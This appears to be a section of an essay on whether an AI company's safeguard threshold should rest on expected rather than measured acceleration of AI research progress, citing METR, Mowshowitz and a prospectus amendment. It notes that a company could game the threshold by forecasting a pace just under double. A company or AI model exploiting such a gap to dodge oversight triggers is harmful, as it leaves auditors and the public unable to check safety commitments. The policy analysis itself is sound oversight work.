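### Acting on expected progress

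Benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. If a company's pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year on January 1, its new trend would not be 4.5 points, or three standard errors, above the old one until the second half of April. The company would notice even later if no new model finished training around then. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* dates the change in Anthropic's trend to around October 2025, ten months before the August report. In a prospectus amendment of November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

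A threshold based on expected progress lets a company begin its safeguards before scores show they are needed, but only if its forecasts are good. METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Anthropic had relied on forecasts like these, it wouldn't have expected a doubling.

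Expected progress is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but couldn't publish them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that these reports would restrain a company determined to game them. A company could avoid the threshold by forecasting a pace just under double, such as 1.9 times.

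The word "expect" needs a date and a probability to work as a trigger, because a company that expects to double its pace some day could say it has already met the threshold. Anthropic could promise to act once it sees at least a 25% chance that its pace will average twice the baseline over the next six months. An evaluator with inside access could record each forecast privately and later publish how it compared with the result, without revealing the methods behind the speed-up.
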